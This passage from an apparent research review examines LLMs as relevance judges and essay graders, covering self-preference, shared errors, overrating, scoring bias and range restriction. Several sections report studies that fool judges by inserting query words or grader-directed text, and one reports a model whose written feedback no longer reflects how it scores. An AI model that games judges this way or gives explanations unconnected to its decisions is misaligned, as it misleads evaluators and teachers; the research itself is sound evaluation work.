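(The tau values are for MAP@100.) Meng and colleagues write that re-rankers beat UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of cases. For kappa, this seems to mean that at least one re-ranker equalled or beat UMBRELA in two of the five years. Most re-rankers stayed below it. Still, the re-rankers were not designed as judges, and they came close to UMBRELA, which uses a carefully written prompt and a much larger model. This supports Soboroff's view that ranking documents and judging their relevance are the same job.

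In the next test, each re-ranker sorted the top 1,000 results of a BM25 search, and each judge then scored all eight re-ranked lists plus the plain BM25 list. Each judge tended to give its top scores to its own list and to those of related models. RankLLaMA 7B and 13B each scored their own list highest and the other's second highest.

For a judge's own list, this result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a re-ranker gives passages a, b, c and d scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and labels those above 0.5, a and b, as relevant. Suppose also that a human would accept b and c.

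| List | Average precision, re-ranker's labels | Average precision, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranker's own: a, b, c, d | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Another system's: b, c, a, d | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The re-ranker sorts passages by the same score that decides its labels, so every passage it labels relevant ranks above every passage it labels irrelevant. No other order of these passages can score higher under those labels, regardless of which passages are actually relevant. The other system scores lower even though its list is in the correct order.

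The judges' preference for related models must have another cause, presumably that related models make similar mistakes. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also ranked each other's family second and rated Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to BM25. With human labels, however, the Rank1 lists were clearly better than BM25. In 2019 their MAP@100 was about 0.40 to 0.42, compared with 0.25 for BM25 and 0.43 to 0.46 for the other two families.

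The human scores are imperfect because assessors had never graded 15% to 19% of the top-ten results in Rank1's 2019 lists, compared with 2% to 5% for the other re-rankers. Rank1 was therefore probably better than its human score, and the monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges were even less accurate than they appear. The high scores Rank1 gave its own lists may also be partly deserved.

UMBRELA, which wasn't related to any of the systems in this test, scored plain BM25 about the same as the assessors did, while the monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges overestimated BM25. The comparison covers only nine lists per year, but it fits the view that automatic labels are risky mainly when the judge is related to the systems it grades.

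### Errors that models share

LLM relevance assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors, according to the title of a 2025 paper by Fröbe and colleagues. Meng and colleagues report that the paper also found that judges built like UMBRELA favour search systems that use LLMs. This evidence suggests that different models make similar mistakes, so using a different company's model as the judge is unlikely to be an easy fix.

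In the Brazilian data, the LLM judges also agreed more with each other than with the auditors. The least similar pair of judges had a kappa of 0.63, while the best match between a model and an auditor was 0.53. The highest kappas between judges, 0.82 to 0.91, came from the same model with two different prompts, so they are weak evidence of independent agreement. All three models gave higher grades than the auditors on average, which accounts for some of their agreement with each other. When three LLM judges give a passage the same label, they therefore provide less confirmation than three independent people would.

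Balog and colleagues, as quoted by Clarke and Dietz, found "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers". Clarke and Dietz also cite research on other tasks in which models favoured text written by similar models. In search, that would be a separate problem, because a ranker chooses among existing passages and a judge can favour an LLM-based ranker even if people wrote all of them. If the collection also contains LLM-written text, the two biases could add up.

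The TREC 2025 scores allow a small check for bias towards related models. The judges' ensemble included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and one of the organisers' baseline runs used RankQwen3-32B, a re-ranker from the same family. If that relationship had helped, the run should have done better with the automatic labels than with the human ones, but it came seventh in both rankings. Its nDCG@30 lead over a plain BM25 run was 0.299 with the human labels and 0.290 with the automatic ones. One run over 22 narratives can't rule out a small bias, and the other four models in the ensemble may have diluted any favouritism. The result does suggest that including a distantly related model in a mixed panel is much less of a problem than having a model judge its own ranking.

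## Agreement with human raters on essay quality

In their review of 65 studies, Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97 between LLM and human essay scores. Most of the 38 studies that reported QWK had values above 0.30, but many fell short of 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring. The reviewers did not calculate an average. The results aren't comparable, because some studies reported a single value, some a range over many prompts and models, and some only their best result.

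The review mostly covers older models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, compared with five for Claude and three for Gemini. The review also mixes prompted models with models trained on graded essays. Li and colleagues tried to record which studies had trained their models, but gave up because the information was often unclear or missing. Prompting alone therefore cannot always achieve the high QWKs in the review.

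### Why the figures vary so much

Selective reporting is one cause. In one of the reviewed studies, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essay set. A team that published only its best combination would have reported 0.59. Li and colleagues think selective reporting is more common in computer science, where researchers try to get the best result, than in language and education research.

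Errors in the human scores also lower a judge's agreement with them. If two raters make independent random errors and reach a QWK of $h$ with each other, a judge that made no errors would reach about $2h/(1+h)$ with either of them. That is 0.89 if the raters reach 0.80, and 0.67 if they reach 0.50. A judge can therefore agree with a rater more closely than a second rater does, because only one set of human errors lowers their agreement.

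A wide scale leaves more room for a constant offset, which lowers QWK even when the judge ranks the essays correctly. On a scale from 2 to 12, a judge could get the order and spread of the scores right and still score every essay 3 points too low. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, its QWK would be only 0.33. A scale from 0 to 3 has hardly any room for such an offset.

QWK also depends on how much the essays differ in quality. The table shows this for three classes of 100 pupils, all graded by the same hypothetical judge. In every band, the judge agrees with the human band on 60% of essays, scores 20% one band too high and scores 20% one band too low.

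| Human bands | Exact matches | Average error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 essays in each of bands 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 60% | 0.4 bands | 0.86 |
| 50 in band 3, 50 in band 4 | 60% | 0.4 bands | 0.56 |
| 5 in band 3, 90 in band 4, 5 in band 5 | 60% | 0.4 bands | 0.33 |

The mean squared error is 0.4 in every class. QWK divides this error by the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores, which falls from 2.9 to 0.9 to 0.6 as the class becomes more uniform. This effect, which statisticians call range restriction, gives a judge a lower QWK on a selective course where nearly everyone does well than on a national test, even if its typical error is the same.

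### Near-zero agreement on Italian university essays

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, tested five models on 67 essays from a master's course in psychology. Each essay proposed a project to improve well-being and was 2,500 to 3,000 words long, in Italian. Teachers scored coherence, originality, pertinence and feasibility, for a total of up to 30 points. Each model scored every essay three times with the same rubric, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

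| Grader | Mean total | Standard deviation | QWK | Highest possible QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 26.34 | 2.17 | | |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.14 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28.98 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 27.72 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v2 | 26.79 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 24B | 25.63 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.59 |

The last column, calculated from the means and standard deviations, shows the QWK each model would have reached if its scores had correlated perfectly with the teachers'. Claude gave nearly every essay 28 to 30 points, so its QWK could not have exceeded 0.19 even if it had ranked the essays exactly as the teachers did.

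Range restriction is only part of the explanation. Rank correlations with the teachers' totals were between −0.03 and 0.09, so the models' ordering of the essays was almost unrelated to the teachers'. The best of the five models had a root mean squared error of 2.4 points, slightly worse than the error of about 2.2 points that would result from giving every essay the teachers' average of 26.34.

It is unclear how much of this disagreement comes from the models. Two teachers assessed each essay, but nobody recorded which teacher gave which score, so there is no figure for agreement between the teachers. If they also disagreed about which projects deserved a 27 and which a 28, no judge could have matched them well. The study also includes no model trained on graded essays, and one of its judges, DeepSeek Prover v2, was built for mathematical proofs.

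### High agreement on shorter texts

At the other extreme, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a QWK of 0.89 in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. They used one LLM with six prompts to score 500 texts per grade from pupils in grades 6 to 8 in a southeastern US state. The pupils had read a passage and written part of a story, which two trained raters scored from 0 to 4. Three of the prompts followed a test-design method that specifies in advance what evidence each score requires.

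| | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK, weakest prompt | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QWK, strongest prompt | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| QWK, two human raters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Exact matches, strongest prompt | 60% | 71% | 79% |

The two human raters gave the same score about 91% of the time, and even the strongest prompt, which combined the test-design method with scored examples, fell clearly short of that agreement. The study had no trained model for comparison. Asking the model to reason step by step before scoring lowered QWK by 0.03 to 0.13 in all six comparisons with the matching prompt that had neither reasoning nor examples. These results cover only one model and one kind of writing, but they suggest that reasoning first can make essay scoring worse, as well as relevance labeling.

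Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, found even closer agreement on emails that 30 American college students had written in Chinese. GPT-4o reached a QWK of 0.86 with one certified rater and 0.90 with the other, while the raters reached 0.87 with each other. Gemini 1.5 reached only 0.44 and 0.46 on the same task. With 30 short texts, a few changed scores could shift these figures considerably. The students also ranged from weak to excellent, which makes a high QWK more likely. This study, too, included no trained model.

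### 2026 models on ASAP

On the eight writing tasks of the ASAP set, the newest prompted models still agree with human raters far less than trained models do. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max with plain prompts, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on graded essays from the same tasks. The table shows their results and an earlier one for GPT-4.

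| Grader | Average of eight tasks | Task 1 (scores 2–12) | Task 6 (0–4) | Task 7 (0–30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with rubric | 0.415 | 0.272 | 0.529 | 0.123 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.430 | 0.165 | 0.638 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.446 | 0.231 | 0.650 | 0.184 |
| Trained Qwen3.5-9B | 0.803 | 0.839 | 0.837 | 0.853 |

Jin and colleagues quote a QWK of 0.805 for a single human rater, nearly the same as the trained model's. GPT-5.5, which had to write feedback before giving a score, reached 0.56 on one of the five test sets.

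The prompted models do worst on tasks 1 and 7, where the trained model does best. The texts must therefore contain enough information to predict the human scores, and noisy raters can't be the main problem. More likely, the prompted models lacked information about how the raters used these long scales. DeepSeek and Qwen both scored too harshly overall. When the prompt required them to explain why an essay should not get the next lower score, average agreement rose to 0.471 for DeepSeek and 0.506 for Qwen, still far below 0.8.

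A trained model has an advantage on ASAP because it has seen hundreds of scored essays on each task. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Gemma 3 27B that had been trained on 480 English essays on two topics. It scored all of TOEFL11, which covers eight other topics, and reached a QWK of 0.70 on the three-band scale. The prompted models that Yoshida tried on the same collection reached about 0.6. This suggests that training still helps on new topics, but much less than ASAP results suggest. TOEFL11 does not include the two raters' separate scores, so their agreement with each other is unknown.

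### 2026 models on university assignments

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of recent models on real coursework in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on the usual scale from 0 to 100. For each model, they tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, kept the one with the smallest error and tested it on the remaining 608. Testing on separate assignments guards against reporting a prompt that only happened to suit the essays used to choose it.

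| University | QWK, three models | Standard deviation of human marks | Average error, models combined | QWK, models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.48 to 0.61 | 9.0 | 5.2 marks | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 0.35 to 0.41 | 7.0 | 5.2 marks | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.28 to 0.33 | 11.2 | 8.3 marks | 0.34 |

Cambridge and Nottingham are close to a real case of range restriction. Their average error is the same, but Nottingham's marks vary less and its QWK is much lower. A narrow spread of marks doesn't explain every low QWK, though, since Manchester Metropolitan has the widest spread and the lowest QWK. Its average error is 3.1 marks higher than Cambridge's, and Corsi and colleagues calculated that its different mix of grades explains only 0.4 of those marks. The rest comes from larger errors on assignments in the same grade band, possibly because the tasks, the students'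 writing or the marking differed.

By QWK, GPT-5.4 was the best model at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities. A university that picked its judge based on another university's results could easily pick the wrong one.

Each of these assignments has only one final mark, so Corsi and colleagues took their human benchmark from older research on British degrees, where first and second markers correlated at 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's rank correlation was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.46 at Nottingham. Only the Cambridge result falls within the human range, which is a weak test because it is so wide and depends so much on the course. Nobody trained a model on these assignments for comparison.

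### Short answers, a different task

Scoring a short answer mostly means judging whether a pupil has understood something, rather than how well the pupil writes. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 QWK values from studies of both trained and prompted models that used the same ten short-answer questions for schoolchildren.

Agreement was lower on questions that required pupils to interpret a text than on science questions. It was also lower for GPT-style models than for models such as BERT, which process text in both directions. Hardy puts this second gap at 0.37, but that figure is easy to misread because the analysis converts each QWK to another scale with the formula $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}$. On that scale the gap is about 0.39, which would lower a QWK of 0.78 by 0.20, to about 0.58. One of the seven versions of the analysis found a much smaller gap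 that could be due to chance, and Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of the effects.

The analysis also found no link between how well human raters agreed with each other on a question and how well models agreed with them. But it covered only ten questions, and the estimate is compatible with a moderate positive or negative link, so it can't establish much about whether tasks that are easy for people are also easy for model judges.

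Hardy adds that nearly every other paper on these ten questions either did not report QWK or left out some of the questions. Hardy suspects that the papers' authors were hiding poor results, which would make the models look better in published work than they are.

QWK can be much higher for mathematics answers. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), GPT-5 reached a QWK of 0.95, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.81 although it matched the human score only 54% of the time. This is nearly the reverse of range restriction, because QWK can be high despite many small errors.

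### Harsh, generous and bunched scores

LLM judges can be more generous or harsher than human raters when grading essays. In the Italian study, four of the five models gave higher scores than the teachers, by up to 2.8 points out of 30. The models in the ASAP test were too harsh. All three models in the British study were also too harsh, by an average of 0.8 to 4.2 marks depending on the model and university.

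The models' tendency to bunch marks together is more consistent. All six prompts that Xiong and colleagues tried produced too many 2s, the middle score. The worst prompt produced a 2 for about 59% of the texts, while the human raters gave a 2 to 20%. In the British study, the models' marks had standard deviations 46% to 83% as large as that of the human marks. The table shows the effect on assignments at different levels, using the three models' combined marks.

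| Human mark | Combined mark compared with the human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 higher |
| 50 to 59 | 2.9 higher |
| 60 to 64 | 1.7 lower |
| 65 to 69 | 3.9 lower |
| 70 and above | 11.9 lower |

In Britain a mark of 70 or more earns a first-class grade, so the best students would lose the most. Some of this pattern would appear with a second human marker too. If two markers correlate at 0.7 and use the same spread, assignments that the first marks 15 below average will be only 10.5 below average, on average, with the second, because some very low marks are partly bad luck. But a second marker would not usually use half the spread, so this effect does not fully explain the bunching in the models' marks.

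Prompting the models to avoid bunching their marks did not make any of them more accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards enlarges the errors along with the real differences. For Claude, adding a constant to every mark brought QWK to 0.46 and the average error to 6.7 marks. Stretching the marks as well raised QWK to 0.49 but also raised the average error to 7.6.

Averaging several models doesn't solve the problem either, because they tend to err in the same direction. All three models' marks were above the human mark, or all three below it, on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues read this as shared error, and the pattern persisted when they held the human mark constant. But three accurate models would also agree about any quality that the human marker had overlooked. Without a second human mark, it is hard to tell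 how often the models shared an error and how often the marker was wrong.

### Trait scores

A total score can look reasonable even when the trait scores behind it contain very little information. In the Italian study, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 all averaged 6.00 out of 6 for pertinence, so they gave practically every essay full marks. Of the trait scores, only Claude's for originality correlated statistically significantly with the teachers' scores, and the correlation was weak (0.27). With about twenty correlations to test, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

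Scoring by trait does not reliably improve the overall mark. In the British study, Gemini's error fell when it scored criterion by criterion, Claude did better when it first chose a degree class and then a mark within it, and the method made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Trait scores can still be useful to pupils, but only after a check against human scores for each trait.

### Do judges and raters give the same reasons?

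Two graders can give an essay the same score for different reasons. Hua and colleagues asked the models to explain their scores and compared these explanations with those of one human rater. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table omits Gemini 2.0, which has only one text in the last column.

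| Model | QWK with this rater | Similarity when scores matched | Similarity when scores differed by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For five of the six models, explanations were on average more like the human rater's when the scores differed, although Hua and colleagues conclude that they were consistently more alike when the scores matched. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, but its explanations were less like the rater's than o1's were.

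The measure is too crude to show whether the graders gave the same reasons. Two explanations that discuss grammar in similar words will look alike even if one praises it and the other criticises it. The researchers also deleted all non-English characters before the comparison, which removed any Chinese phrases the graders had quoted as evidence. The second rater's explanations weren't available, so it is unknown how similar two human explanations would be.

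Jin and colleagues offer clearer evidence that good scores don't require good explanations. They trained one version of their model with rewards only for correct scores, though it still had to write feedback first. On one test set, its QWK rose from 0.33 to 0.80, while the share of feedback checks it passed fell from 0.70 to 0.56. GPT-5.5 checked the feedback using 166 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it fitted the essay. Removing the feedback from both training and use barely changed the model's QWK. The explanations had evidently stopped contributing to the scores, so they would have misled a teacher who read them to understand a grade.

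### Differences between groups of writers

When a judge scores two groups differently, part of the gap may already be in the human scores. Suppose human raters give group A an average of 4.0 and group B 3.5, while a judge gives them 4.2 and 3.3. The judge's score gap is 0.9, but the human scores already have a gap of 0.5. The remaining 0.4 is the gap in the judge's errors, and only this part is evidence that the judge treats the groups differently from the raters. If the raters are unfair to group B, a judge that copies them perfectly will be unfair too, even though it has no error gap.

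#### First language

Gayed's test has 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages, enough to roughly separate the gap in human scores from the gap in the model's errors. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, against 17% of the Japanese speakers'. Among essays in the same human band, the model still scored German speakers 0.55 standard deviations above the band's average and French speakers 0.32 above, but Korean and Japanese speakers 0.34 below. Of the essays that human raters had put in the low band, the model placed 52% of those by speakers of European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

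This could come from the breadth of the bands rather than from bias. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group that writes better overall will probably have more of its medium essays near 3.5. Consistent with this, the 11 groups rank almost the same by the model's offset as by their share of high-band essays (rank correlation 0.96).

The last column gives a rough estimate of the gaps that a grader with no bias would produce, assuming that each group's true scores follow a bell curve matching its shares of low, medium and high essays.

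| Human band | Gap in the model's scores, European minus East Asian languages | Gap expected without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 points | 0.02 points |
| Medium | 0.33 points | 0.09 points |
| High | 0.30 points | 0.17 points |

Human rating errors would widen the expected gap, because a low rating is more often a mistake in a group that writes well on average. If a quarter of the variation in human scores within each group were error, the expected gap would grow by about 0.1 points in each band. That would explain most of the gap for high essays, but not for low or medium ones. A modest error gap against speakers of East Asian languages therefore seems likely, though confirming it would require the original half-point scores. The mix of training essays doesn't appear to be the cause, since Korean and Spanish speakers wrote about the same number of them but had opposite offsets.

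Gayed also cites an earlier test in which a trained GPT-3.5 scored German speakers 0.29 standard deviations higher than human raters did, the largest overrating among the four language groups tested. Both results come from trained models, so a prompted judge could behave differently.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French language certificates, found no gender bias in its trained scorers. Differences by language of use appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly. For those essays, language accounted for up to 20% of the variation in one measure of accuracy and, after controlling for the human score, up to 11% of the variation in the error. The study found no bias in a second collection of essays.

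#### Race, income and dialect

Most of the evidence here on race and income is about how labels in the prompt affect scores. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower scores when the prompt suggested that the pupil came from a poor family or an underperforming public school. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade text twice, changing only the word for the pupil's race in the prompt. The text scored 1 out of 2 with "White" and 0 with "Black".

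Hardy's example is alarming, but it is only one pair of replies, and ChatGPT can give different scores to identical prompts. Measuring the effect would require scoring many texts repeatedly with each label. Because only the label would change, any consistent difference in scores between labels would be error.

Leaving such labels out of the prompt may not be enough to prevent bias. Corsi and colleagues cite research in which models inferred a writer's gender, race or first language from the essay itself, and the bias was strongest when the inference was correct. Dialect could have the same effect, and Hardy cites findings that African-American English can trigger bias in language models. To measure the size of this effect on essay scores, researchers would need essays by speakers of different dialects, each scored independently by several people, so that they could compare the model's errors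 on essays of equal quality.

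## Overrating and surface features that sway the label

LLM judges usually give the higher label when they disagree with people about relevance. Researchers call this overrating. Some features, such as words copied from the query, can raise a text's label without making the text more useful.

### How often small models overrate

Yu and colleagues had four small open models label passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks with versions of UMBRELA's prompt. When choosing between two labels, the models overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%. With grades from 0 to 3, they overrated 45% to 67% and underrated 5% to 12%. They often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3.

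These shares make the models look more lenient than they are, because most of the passages are irrelevant and, with two labels, a judge can overrate only the irrelevant ones. The published kappas imply that assessors labelled about 14.6% of the 2020 passages relevant, which is enough to calculate each judge's error rate on relevant and irrelevant passages separately.

| Judge, 2020, two labels | Overrated | Underrated | Irrelevant passages it accepted | Relevant passages it missed |
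|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.8% | 1.7% | 52% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.6% | 6.2% | 22% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.3% | 4.4% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.4% | 2.8% | 27% | 19% |

All four models labeled more passages relevant than the assessors did, and Yu and colleagues conclude that overrating is a bias of all four and not random error. Gemma is clearly lenient, but for Llama and Mistral the large number of irrelevant passages is enough to explain the excess. Llama overrated three times as many passages as it underrated, yet its error rate was about twice as high on relevant passages as on irrelevant ones.

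### Confidence on wrong labels

The models gave their incorrect labels about the same probability as their correct ones. With two labels, the average probability was above 0.95 for both. With four grades, which Yu and colleagues then merged into two, Gemma gave its correct "relevant" labels for 2019 an average probability of 0.987 and its incorrect ones 0.989. Llama had the largest gap, with 0.908 for correct labels and 0.870 for incorrect ones for 2020.

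Keeping only confident labels therefore does little to lower the share of wrong ones. On the 2020 data, Qwen labelled about 35 of every 100 passages relevant, and 23 of those labels were wrong. If 90% of the correct labels and 90% of the wrong ones pass the filter, about 32 remain, of which 21 are wrong. About two thirds of the labels are still wrong, but the team may trust them more because they passed the filter.

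A filter might still catch some errors among the least confident labels, because averages can hide a difference there. A few hundred human labels would be enough to check this by comparing error rates above and below the cut-off. The comparison should treat "relevant" and "irrelevant" labels separately, because a model may be more confident about one than the other.

### Do larger models overrate less?

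Newer and larger models still overrate, but by much less. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) used UMBRELA's prompt with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows how far these two models' grades exceeded the assessors' grades on average, alongside the same figure for the four small models. The two studies used slightly different selections of passages.

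| Judge, grades 0 to 3 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.74 | +0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.56 | +0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.56 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.46 | +0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.17 | +0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.11 | +0.19 |

GPT-5.1 without reasoning was 0.24 too high for 2019, which is also closer to the Claude models than to the small ones. But the improvement depends on the passages, since both Claude models were 0.34 too high for 2021.

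A small average excess can also hide large errors in both directions. Of the passages that assessors graded 3 in 2019, Sonnet graded 24% as 0. The share was 17% for 2020 and only 0.1% for 2021. Subtracting the average excess from every grade would make these errors worse.

Overrating affects the top of the scale as well as the bottom. According to counts cited by Arabzadeh and Clarke, UMBRELA gave 14% fewer 0s and 26% more 3s than the assessors over the 2019 to 2021 tracks. In the Brazilian legal collection, Fernandes and colleagues found that a prompt asking for a rationale produced better system rankings but did not reduce the bias in the labels.

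These studies of larger models don't compare the models' confidence on correct and incorrect relevance labels, so it is unclear whether a confidence filter would work better with larger models.

### Why "irrelevant" is the safer label

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models with NIST's assessors on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 tracks, 33% of which the assessors had labelled relevant. The table shows how often five of the models were right when they gave each label, after being given a short prompt with only the grade definitions.

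| Judge | Passages it labelled relevant | "Relevant" labels that were right | "Irrelevant" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% |

Leniency partly explains why some LLM judges are usually right when they label a passage irrelevant. A judge that accepts nearly everything rejects only the clearest cases. Command-R+ was right 98% of the time when it answered "irrelevant", but it gave that answer for only 16% of the passages.

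The rest comes from the share of relevant passages. GPT-4o accepted about as many passages as the assessors did, yet its "irrelevant" labels were still more reliable. With $p$ again the share of relevant passages, and $t$ and $f$ the shares of relevant and irrelevant ones that the judge accepts, the chance that each label is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{"relevant"}) = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{"irrelevant"}) = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-f)(1-p) + (1-t)p}$$

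For the judge in the 100-passage example, $t$ is 0.85 and $f$ is 0.225. The table shows how changing only the mix of passages affects its labels.

| Share of relevant passages | "Relevant" labels that are right | "Irrelevant" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 84% |
| 20% | 49% | 95% |
| 3.5% | 12% | 99% |

The last row is realistic for a deep pool. In the part of Robust04 that Agichtein and colleagues used for evaluation, only 3.5% of the documents were relevant.

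This suggests letting the judge discard passages and having people check the ones it accepts. But the judge can discard many of the relevant passages even when most of its "irrelevant" labels are right. On the 2020 data, about 96% of Qwen's "irrelevant" labels were right, but the passages it wrongly rejected made up 19% of all the relevant ones. If the aim is to find every relevant document, someone should also read a sample of the rejected passages.

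### Words from the query

GPT-4 wrongly labelled one passage relevant to the query "business architect role definition". The passage lists questions about what a business architect does, what the career path is and which certifications exist, but answers none of them. Alaofi and colleagues noticed that many wrongly accepted passages were like this, so they counted query words. The irrelevant passages that GPT-4o accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it rejected. The extended journal version, *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (2026), reports that this difference was statistically significant for all nine models.

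The counts alone don't show that the query's words caused the errors. Relevant passages also tend to contain those words, so any sensible grader gives the words some weight, and a second human assessor's disagreements with the first might show the same pattern. To test for a causal effect, Alaofi and colleagues inserted the query at a random point in texts made of 100 randomly drawn words and in real passages that the assessor and the model had both graded 0. The right grade for both kinds of text is still 0. The table gives the average grade over three prompts, on the scale from 0 to 3.

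| Judge | Random words plus query | Irrelevant passage plus query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Command-R | 0.79 | 1.39 |

With the short prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of the random texts. GPT-4o passed this test perfectly but was still slightly vulnerable when the surrounding passage made sense. The real passages all started at 0, so any change in the model's answer could only raise the average. Inserting an unrelated sentence of the same length would have shown how much of the increase came from the query itself.

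Kappa only roughly predicted this weakness. Across all combinations of model and prompt, its correlation with the average error was −0.68, so combinations with higher kappa tended to have smaller errors, but some with a good kappa still did badly. Text that addresses the grader directly can also raise scores.

#### The goldfish test

Yu and colleagues separated the meaning of an answer from its words. They took passages that the assessors and the model had both found irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

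- a sentence saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives in suitable conditions, which answers the query without using its words;
- a sentence presenting the terms "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping, which uses the words but answers nothing;
- the query itself.

Given the real answer, most of the models graded it 1 or 2 and rarely 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. But NIST's definition of grade 2 covers an answer hidden among other material, so a 2 is arguably correct here. Only the 1s and 0s would then be too low, and some of those may be due to the odd wording, which requires a reader to work out that an orange cyprinid is a goldfish.

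The other two versions are clearer evidence. The sentence about word grouping raised Gemma's grades about as much as the real answer did, while Qwen still gave most passages a 0. When the added text was just the query, Gemma gave a 3 to most of the irrelevant passages, and Mistral and Qwen did so much less often.

#### Does this help keyword search?

A judge that rewards query words could favour search systems that rank by them. Alaofi and colleagues tested this in the journal version with 163 runs from the 2021 and 2022 tracks, and found that LLM labels may help traditional systems more than neural ones. This is a separate concern from judges favouring related rankers. The capable judges' statistically significant conclusions never contradicted significant ones from the assessors, though these judges sometimes missed real improvements.

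Saha and colleagues doubt that query words explain many false positives. For irrelevant Wikipedia articles, they compared the probability of relevance from Llama 3.1 8B with the BM25 keyword score and found rank correlations of only 0.26 and 0.28. However, these articles all came from the top 100 search results, so most probably matched the query's words well, and the narrow range of scores could hide a strong effect.

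Newer models still show the effect, but it is harder to demonstrate with natural text. For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a 2 to a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the assessor gave it a 0. However, the query is badly worded, and the passage does supply a name. For a query about the politician London Breed, Sonnet correctly gave a 0 to a passage about a dog trainer called London.

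### Length and style of a passage

To test how length affects grades, Yu and colleagues sampled up to 20 passages per query for each grade a model had given. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a shorter and a longer version of each passage and checked that the meaning stayed the same. All four models gave the shorter versions lower grades. Lengthening the passages raised many low grades but could lower the highest ones.

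The sampling makes the result for longer passages ambiguous. A passage that starts at 0 can only go up and one that starts at 3 can only go down, so random changes in grade would produce the same pattern. Random changes can't explain why shortening lowered grades in general, but some of the summaries may have lost the detail that answered the query, and Gemini's check that the overall meaning survived might have missed this.

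Rewriting the passages in the active or passive voice barely changed the models' grades. These small models therefore seem sensitive to length and to the query's words, but not to grammatical voice.

### Changing an essay without improving it

Testing surface features is harder with essays because some of them are part of what the rubric rewards. Spelling mistakes should lower the score if the rubric counts errors. The expected result for each change has to be clear before the test begins:

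| Change to the essay | What the score should do |
|---|---|
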